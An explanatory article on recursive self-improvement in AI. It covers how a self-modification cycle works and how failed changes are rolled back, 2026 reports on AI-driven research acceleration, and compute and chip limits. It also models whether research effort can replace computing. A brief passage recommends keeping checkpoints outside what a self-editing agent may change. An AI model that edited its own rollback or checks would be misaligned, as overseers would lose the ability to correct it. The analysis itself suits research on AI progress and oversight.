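# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems: hardware limits, software stability and the rollback of failed changes

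## What recursive self-improvement is and how one cycle works

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system changes its own code, training or design, and the changed version then makes the next change. Most software depends on people to improve it. In RSI, each change also affects the system's ability to make further changes, so a good change can make later ones easier or better, and a bad one can spoil them. The pace depends on the computing power available for testing ideas and on the quality of the system that proposes them. It also depends, though people discuss this less, on how many changes do harm and how long it takes to catch or undo them.

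### One term, several meanings

People often disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun because they define it differently. The loosest definition covers any contribution AI makes to the development of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an autumn 2026 report, uses this definition, describing RSI as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that standard, RSI began several years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

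The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses RSI much more strictly, to mean only an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without any human intervention.

Other people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. This depends partly on whether more research effort can substitute for computing power.

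In practice, one of these meanings can apply without the others. A company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down, if the remaining ideas got harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. Progress could also speed up a great deal while people still made every important decision. News coverage tends to shift from one meaning to another. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* first uses RSI to mean Anthropic's reliance on its own technology to produce future models, which is current practice, and one sentence later uses it to mean a capability that AI does not yet have. Each statement is defensible under its own meaning of the term.

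### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in his 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The core argument doesn't specify how long each new design takes, what the machine needs to build and test it, or what happens when the new design is worse than the old one.

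Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can modify its own architecture as well as learn new facts. Good began with a machine already better than the best human engineers, but a seed AI only needs to be good enough at engineering itself. Today's systems only partly fit this description, because a language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set in training, and neither people nor the model can rewrite those by hand the way a programmer rewrites source code. A present-day system can, however, easily rewrite the ordinary program around the model.

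### One cycle, step by step

That surrounding program, called the harness, consists of the prompts, tools and code that turn a language model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. Suppose a coding agent has a tool for editing files. The agent gives the tool a first line number, a last line number and some new text, and the tool replaces those lines with the new text. One cycle of self-modification might go like this (the numbers are invented).

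1. Propose. The agent reads the logs of its recent failures and finds a pattern. After its first edit to a file the lines below have shifted, the agent goes on using the old line numbers, and the second edit lands in the wrong place. It proposes a tool that takes the exact old text in place of line numbers, and that refuses to act if the text occurs more than once.
2. Build. The agent writes the new tool into a copy of its own code. The version in use is the incumbent and the changed copy is the candidate. Nothing that anyone relies on has changed yet.
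3. Test. An evaluator, meaning the tests and scoring code that decide whether a candidate is better, gives both versions the same 100 programming tasks. The incumbent solves 50 and the candidate 56.
4. Adopt or reject. A gate turns the results into a decision. If the rule is "take the higher score", the candidate goes through. Six tasks is thin evidence, though: if chance affects the two scores independently, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The new tool may be no better at all, in which case adopting it is a false acceptance.
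5. Watch. The agent now does real work with the new tool. Perhaps the test tasks contained only short files. In long, repetitive configuration files the old text often occurs twice, the tool refuses, and the agent abandons jobs that it used to finish. This is a regression, the loss of something the system could do before the change.
6. Undo. If there is a checkpoint, a saved state from before the change, an operator or a program can restore it. This is a rollback. It brings back the old tool along with the old fault.

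The loop becomes recursive in the next cycle, when the agent uses the new tool to write its next change. Only some improvements feed back in this way. A better editing tool helps the agent make later changes because those changes are also code, while a prompt that makes it better at summarising contracts mostly does not. If the new tool corrupts files, the agent has to use the faulty tool to repair it, a problem that also occurs with compilers that compile themselves. The checkpoint and the code that restores it are therefore safer outside the part that the agent may edit.

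Some real systems keep an archive of many earlier versions and start new changes from any of them, so there is no single current version.

### What a cycle can change, and what it costs

An agent that rewrites its harness does not change the model inside it. Deeper changes alter the training recipe (the data, learning algorithm and settings that produce a model), the model's weights, or the chips everything runs on. Laboratories publish few cycle times, so the ranges below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

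| What changes | What one trial involves | Time per cycle | Cost per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Running the agent on a set of tasks, with no training | Minutes to a day | Tens to thousands of dollars |
| Training recipe | Training small models, then larger ones to see whether the gain holds | Hours for a small model, weeks at larger scale | A few dollars to millions |
| Weights | Further training of an existing model, or a new model from scratch | Hours to weeks for further training, months for a new frontier model | Hundreds of dollars to hundreds of millions or more |
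| Chip design | Simulation, manufacture and installation | Two years or more | Hundreds of millions of dollars for an advanced chip |

The first row uses inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models. The next two mainly use experiment compute, the power used to try out ideas, until a change goes into a final training run. The fast cycles happen within the slow ones. An agent can go through hundreds of versions of its harness during the life of one set of weights, all running on the same model.

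How often new models appear is a poor guide to how long a cycle takes, because training runs can overlap. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models in 2026, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. That is roughly one every month or two, but each model could have taken far longer to go from first idea to finished weights.

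### Where things stand in late 2026

Most figures for AI's current share of AI research come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task end to end from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The post *2027* on the blog therandomarchivist puts the company's own figure for February at under 1%. That is a very steep rise, but a measure based on a threshold can jump when many tasks are just below it.

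In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of its two reports under that title, announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. By its own count, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end presumably counts in full.

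OpenAI's success rates are more informative, though they too are self-reported, and in the September report an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the follow-up report, OpenAI estimates that the rate at which agents finished tasks on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote in the September data. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

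OpenAI also formally rates its models on AI self-improvement, one of the categories of dangerous capability it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. In July, none of its new models reached the High threshold in this category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdict from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to outside users that meets the High threshold, and that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. In the framework's 2025 text, a model at the High level is about as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Fully automated AI research belongs to the next level, Critical.

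The tests behind the rating are narrower than its name suggests. As thezvi lists them, they ask a model to:

- find out why a past research experiment failed
- write a faster kernel (a small program that performs one calculation on a chip)
- shorten the training of a small language model
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget
- build a model for a machine-learning competition

According to therandomarchivist, Astra cut training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59% in the third of these tests, which used short experiments on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. These savings came from real changes to a training recipe, but savings on a small model may not carry over to a large one. In all five tests, somebody else had also already chosen the problem.

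Google's public statements are vaguer. Therandomarchivist reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up training and releases. The source gives both remarks secondhand and without figures. They are consistent with RSI in the loose sense but are not evidence of it in the strict sense.

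Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing treats RSI as a risk to investors. According to CBS News, the company warns that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that are hard to detect or repair, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds a statement that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. The commentator Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and interprets "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan. The risk warnings describe what could happen, and a company has legal reasons to list possible risks broadly.

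*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in October by RAND, an American policy research institute, concludes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, even though several laboratories say that AI writes most of their new code. This conclusion covers only disclosed systems, and the most capable models are often unreleased. Sarma and colleagues also found it unclear how much AI speeds up the research, because no one systematically reports how much of it AI does or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

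METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic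 in October 2026* (2026).

Even if the 1.9 figure is taken at face value, people still direct the feedback loop. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A growth rate that has doubled once also won't necessarily keep rising. The figure is, however, close to a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached that threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July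 already had.

In informal polls and interviews cited in the assessment, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. If that were right and their work were the only limit on progress, the models should be improving far more than twice as fast. Employees may well overestimate their own speed-up. Some of the gap could also come from delays that faster staff can't shorten, such as waiting for experiments to run on the available chips. METR saw no bottleneck, including experiment compute, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this. Even if METR is right, a bottleneck could still slow progress considerably.

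## How computing throughput limits the number of trials

A faster researcher, human or AI, still has to wait for experiments. More chips would help when the laboratory has too few to run everything worth trying, but they would help very little when a single experiment takes a long time from start to finish.

### Where the computation goes

Proposing a change uses inference compute. Building the candidate takes almost no compute for a harness edit, which only means saving a file, but for a new training recipe it is usually the most compute-intensive part of the cycle. Testing also uses inference compute, and can use a lot if every test task is a long agent session.

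*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models experiment, inference and training compute separately, because a shortage of any one could hold up the whole loop. But a laboratory can often move chips from one use to another, so part of the problem is how the laboratory allocates them.

The proposing step used to cost too little to matter, but at OpenAI the median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 in October 2026 at API list prices (what an outside customer would pay), and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates that growth rate from the same kind of data. The real cost to OpenAI is presumably well below list price. Still, when OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%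 of their team's compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers would accept fewer experiments in exchange for better help with each one.

### A budget for trials

The number of trials that a laboratory can afford follows from a short formula:

trials per day = computation available per day ÷ (computation to build one candidate + computation to test it)

If proposals draw on the same budget, their cost belongs in the brackets too. The examples below leave it out and assume a team has a computing budget of $10,000 a day.

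Suppose that the coding agent with the new file-editing tool from the previous section costs nothing to build, and that each of the 100 test tasks costs 50 cents to run. The team tests the incumbent once and reuses its score, so each trial costs $50, and a budget of $10,000 a day covers 200 trials. But 100 tasks gave a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to confirm a gain of 6 points. With 1,200 tasks the standard error falls to about 2 points, but each trial costs $600 and the team can afford only about 17 a day. At a fixed throughput, the team can therefore make each trial more reliable only by running fewer of them.

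For a training recipe the arithmetic is different because building dominates. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data then needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money like this:

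cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. For the H800, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the estimate assumes a utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% in ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training the small model takes about 135 chip-hours and costs $270.

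| Trial | Build | Test (invented) | Trials on $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness edit, 100 tasks | $0 | $50 | 200 |
| Harness edit, 1,200 tasks | $0 | $600 | about 17 |
| Recipe change, 1 billion parameters | $270 | $30 | about 33 |
| Recipe change, 10 billion parameters | $27,000 | $300 | one every 2.7 days |
| Recipe change, 100 billion parameters | $2.7 million | $3,000 | one every nine months |

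If a model with ten times the parameters is also trained on ten times the data, its training takes a hundred times as much computation. This is why laboratories try ideas on small models first.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's use of AI in its own research, describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the inexpensive trials only partly showed what would work at that scale.

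### Why more machines don't always save time

At $2 per chip-hour, $10,000 a day pays for about 208 chips running continuously. If the team gives eight chips to each small-model run, it can do 26 runs at once, each taking about 17 hours. With twice as many chips, the team could do 52 runs at once, but each would still take about 17 hours.

The team could instead put all 208 chips on one run, but that would speed it up only to a point. Training consists of many thousands of steps. Each step measures the model's errors on a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so the steps must run in order. Chips can share the work within a step, but they have to exchange results before the next one begins. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps of 2 seconds each, of which 1.5 seconds is arithmetic that more chips can divide and half a second is communication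 that they can't. The run takes about 56 hours, and would still take about 14 with unlimited chips.

Engineers can also use bigger batches and fewer steps. This works well at first, but beyond some batch size the extra data mostly repeats information already in the batch, and the number of steps needed hardly falls further.

The same problem arises between cycles. Recursive improvement needs results in sequence, since the changed system makes the next change. Parallel trials let a system pick the best of many candidates, but the benefit grows slowly. If the quality of candidates follows a bell curve and testing is perfect, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it. Ten rounds of 10 candidates, each round starting from the last winner, use the same 100 trials as one big round and could gain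 up to 15 standard deviations, provided that the gains add up and don't get harder to find. That is a big assumption, but ten rounds would still gain more than one big round even if the total fell well short of 15, though they would take ten times as long.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point about partial speed-ups in 1967. If a share f of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

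overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f/s + 1 − f)

Suppose a research cycle takes 12 hours, with 2 hours of thinking and 10 hours of experiment. Making the thinking ten times faster shortens the cycle to 10.2 hours, a speed-up of 1.18 times. Even instant thinking would only shorten it to 10 hours, a speed-up of 1.2 times. Halving the experiment time without changing the thinking time gives a speed-up of 1.7 times. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the experiment from 10 hours to 1.2, even with instant thinking.

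This helps explain why, as the last section noted, Anthropic staff with the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive while METR found model scores growing only 1.9 times as fast as before. If half of each cycle had been human work and half waiting, making the work 12 times faster would make the whole cycle only 1.85 times faster. The even split is just an illustration, since nobody has published the real proportions, and the close match with METR's figure is a coincidence. But the example shows that the two figures can be consistent.

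Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to the company's own organisation and reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude started producing much more code. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the runtime of machine-learning experiments as the main constraint in a scenario where advanced AI speeds up research. These answers are compatible, because speeding up one stage of research can make another stage the slowest.

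Amdahl's formula assumes that the work stays the same, which is its main weakness here. A researcher with plenty of time to think can shorten the 10 hours by catching a bug before launching a run, stopping a hopeless run after an hour, or designing a smaller experiment that answers the same question. How far thinking can substitute for computing is disputed, and the figure of 1.2 holds only for a cycle without any such substitution.

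### What holds back the chips

A chip's peak speed is how fast it can do arithmetic when the data is already in place, which it often isn't. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip in wide use since 2025, can do about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and read about 8 terabytes per second from its memory. To produce one token with a model of 70 billion parameters, stored in 70 gigabytes, the chip has to read all the parameters, which takes about 9 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

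The usual remedy is to serve hundreds of conversations at once, so that each weight is used for all of them every time it is read from memory. This greatly raises total throughput, but each conversation still gets at most about 114 tokens a second. An agent that needs 50,000 tokens to think through one change therefore takes at least seven minutes, however many other agents run alongside it. Engineers can read the weights faster by spreading them over several chips, until communication between the chips becomes the limit.

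Communication gets slower with distance. The B200's direct links to neighbouring chips carry up to 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions, and a typical network connection between racks carries less than a tenth of that. Between cities, travel time also matters, because a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres. If two sites that far apart exchange results once per training step, the delay adds only minutes to a run of 100,000 steps. If they exchange results 200 times per step, as they might when one site holds half of every layer of the network, the delay adds 28 hours. Laboratories therefore try to keep the parts of a run that communicate most often in one place.

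In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) introduce a new index of inference performance and note that faster memory and better software can improve running speed by more than one would expect from the peak figure. They write for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They also report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

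The leading laboratories' spending on compute is growing faster than the total supply of computing capacity. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. He puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Spending doesn't directly measure capacity, but a buyer whose spending grows faster than total supply is either taking a larger share or paying more per unit, and neither can continue indefinitely.

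Adding capacity also takes time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term compute typically costs more per unit. A system that found a way to use twice as many chips productively could not get them within a week at close to the normal price.

Electricity is a further constraint. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, and perhaps 1.5 to 2 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site can power roughly 500,000 to 650,000 of them. Connecting a site of that size to the grid is slow. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments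 Through 2045* reports. Where power is the scarce input, work done per kilowatt matters more than speed per chip. OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar emphasises this measure for Jalapeño, the company's first inference chip, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*. She claims the chip had more peak throughput per kilowatt, and a shorter delay per token, than the commercial systems it was compared with, though this is the company's account of its own product, based on one public benchmark and a single model.

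Today's chips are far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A B200 uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or 150 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, perhaps a thousand, which still leaves a gap of around 100,000 times. Ordinary silicon probably can't close most of that gap, because transistors have to switch reliably and wires have to carry charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of the time, with wide uncertainty. Newer chips have already achieved some of that gain. There is still much room for improvement, but each step requires a new chip design, which takes years.

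### How laboratories divide their computing

According to the best-known estimate, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI made this estimate by combining press reports on OpenAI's total compute expenses with its own cost estimates for the models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

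Besides experiments, the 90% includes generating synthetic data, basic research and training models that OpenAI never released, so the result is not quite "90% went to experiments", as people often shorten it. The figure is also a share of spending. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, so their share of the arithmetic would be smaller.

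Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two Chinese companies after both went public in January 2026. For the periods examined, final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. A company that copies what already works at the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, but a sample of three companies is too small to support much more than that observation.

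The best available data for 2026 comes from Anthropic's stock-market filing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, compared with about 50% a year earlier. That figure combines experiments and final runs, so it neither confirms nor refutes the older 90% estimate. Total research budgets have certainly grown since that estimate, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025.

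AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects how the scenario's leading company might divide its compute. The company uses 35% for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic training data and only 5–10% for running the AIs that do the research. The last share seems the most important to track, given the rapid growth in OpenAI's agent use.

The split also shows that a laboratory could gain little by reallocating its budget. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, the money saved would have increased its other research computing by only about 11%. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in the first half of 2026, its compute for training, research and internal use would have grown by around 40% to 50%, but it would have lost its revenue. Bigger increases in the number of trials have to come from adding chips or using them better.

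Within research, however, compute is easy to reassign. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total throughput barely changed, though researchers were running different experiments. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter that month. Its available compute had also grown significantly, so the record could reflect better agents, more chips or both.

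### How a system raises its own throughput

An AI system can't order more chips for itself, but it can use its existing chips more efficiently. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the clearest published case, a Google DeepMind system of the same name. Google's Gemini models propose edits to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into an archive.

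One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory but still has free processors can't accept another job, so those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scoring rule for matching jobs to machines, and Google put it into use. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is equivalent to a large number of machines.

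AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel for multiplying large tables of numbers, an operation that Gemini's training uses constantly. The kernel has to cut the tables into tiles that fit the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel had therefore taken up only about 5% of the training time.

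AlphaEvolve also made a more modest improvement to an arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chip, the TPU, by removing some unnecessary bits. Engineers checked that the circuit still computed the same thing and planned to include it in a future chip. Unlike a scheduling rule, which can start saving compute as soon as it is deployed, the new circuit has to wait for the next generation of hardware.

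AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helped to train Gemini faster, forming a loop. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and the feedback slow, on the order of months. A 1% saving in training time allows about 1% more training, so only a long series of such savings would change the pace noticeably.

Anthropic's speedups look much larger. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

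The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster, and the company warns against that reading. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative, because they all start from the same code. The comparison shows a very large improvement in one skill, on a task where a program can measure success within minutes.

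### The ceiling on efficiency gains

The amount of waste in the starting code sets a hard limit on this kind of improvement. If a rewrite does the same arithmetic on the same chip, the largest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the original code reaches. A kernel running at 2% of peak can become at most 50 times as fast, one at 50% can become twice as fast, and one at 80% can become only 1.25 times as fast. A 52-fold speed-up therefore means that the starting code was using less than 2% of the chip's peak, unless Claude also found ways to do less arithmetic.

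Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for large training runs. At the utilisation of 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume, code that reached 100% would run about 3 to 7 times faster. Memory access and communication keep utilisation below 100% in practice, so the real margin is smaller. Doubling utilisation from 35% to 70% would leave less than a further factor of 1.5, however skilled the AI is. If an optimised kernel is only part of a program, Amdahl's law makes the overall speedup smaller than the kernel's. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 30% of the running time makes the whole program 1.18 times faster.

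A system can get past this ceiling by changing the calculations it performs. It might use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the peak speed of many chips, or find a learning algorithm that needs less data. The limit on such improvements may be much further away. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a rough estimate that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching fundamental limits. About a factor of 10,000 of that would make training as efficient as human learning. The rest comes from possible gains beyond the human level, which the paper describes as involving a fair amount of guesswork.

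Changes that only speed up a computation take much less computing to test than changes that may alter the trained model. To check a faster kernel, a system can compare its output with the old kernel's and time both, often within minutes. A new learning algorithm or a coarser number format may make the model better or worse, and the only way to find out is to train it.

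## Whether more research effort can replace computing power

A researcher with time to think can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, so research effort can replace some computing power. It's unclear how much it could replace if AI systems supplied a thousand or a million times as much research effort while the number of chips stayed the same. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem, and much of the disagreement about self-sustaining acceleration is over the value of one number in it.

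### A formula with two inputs

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is the effective research input, which drives progress in algorithms.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research effort, from people and AI systems together.
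- γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much computing matters relative to effort.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its computing per researcher by σ%. At σ = 0 it won't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing. At a very high σ, it will switch almost entirely to whichever input is better value. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

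Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5), computing stays at 1, and research effort rises from 1 to 1,000. At σ = 0.5 the inner exponents are −1, so F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 1,000, about 32. At σ = 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², about 266.

| σ | F with 1,000 times the effort | F with 1,000,000 times the effort | Ceiling on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
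| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling on how far research effort alone can raise F. As effort grows, its term in the formula shrinks toward zero and F approaches γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K, which only more computing can raise. The ceiling can be very low or quite high, and it rises as σ approaches 1.

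### When progress keeps speeding up

To get from research input to the pace of progress, Whitfill and Wu add a second equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it improves. θ is a constant that sets the scale. φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and if φ is above 1, each is easier. λ is at most 1 and accounts for wasted effort when many people or systems work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

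Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Research effort becomes

L = H + A × K(inf) ÷ c

where H is the human researchers, K(inf) is inference compute and c is the computation needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. With all computing held fixed, the growth of A explodes, in the sense that its percentage growth rate rises without limit, under these conditions:

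| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, F levels off at its ceiling, and extra AI researchers stop increasing it. Growth can then speed up only if ideas get easier to find. If they did, progress by a fixed team of humans with a fixed set of computers would also speed up forever, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is 1, F grows with A^(1−γ), which adds (1−γ)λ to the exponent. When σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A, which adds the full λ.

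The median assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the source of the last section's estimate of the limits of software efficiency, correspond to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. The sum is then 0.75 for σ below 1, so progress slows down; 1.05 for σ = 1, so progress only just keeps accelerating; and 1.35 for σ above 1, so progress clearly accelerates.

The middle case is very sensitive to γ. When σ is 1, a laboratory that minimises its costs spends a share γ of its research budget on computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing made up the rest, γ would be two thirds instead of a half, the sum would fall from 1.05 to 0.95, and progress would fizzle out.

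### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of research computing. They then checked how computing per researcher changed as pay rose relative to the price of computing. This gave σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means effort replaces computing easily.

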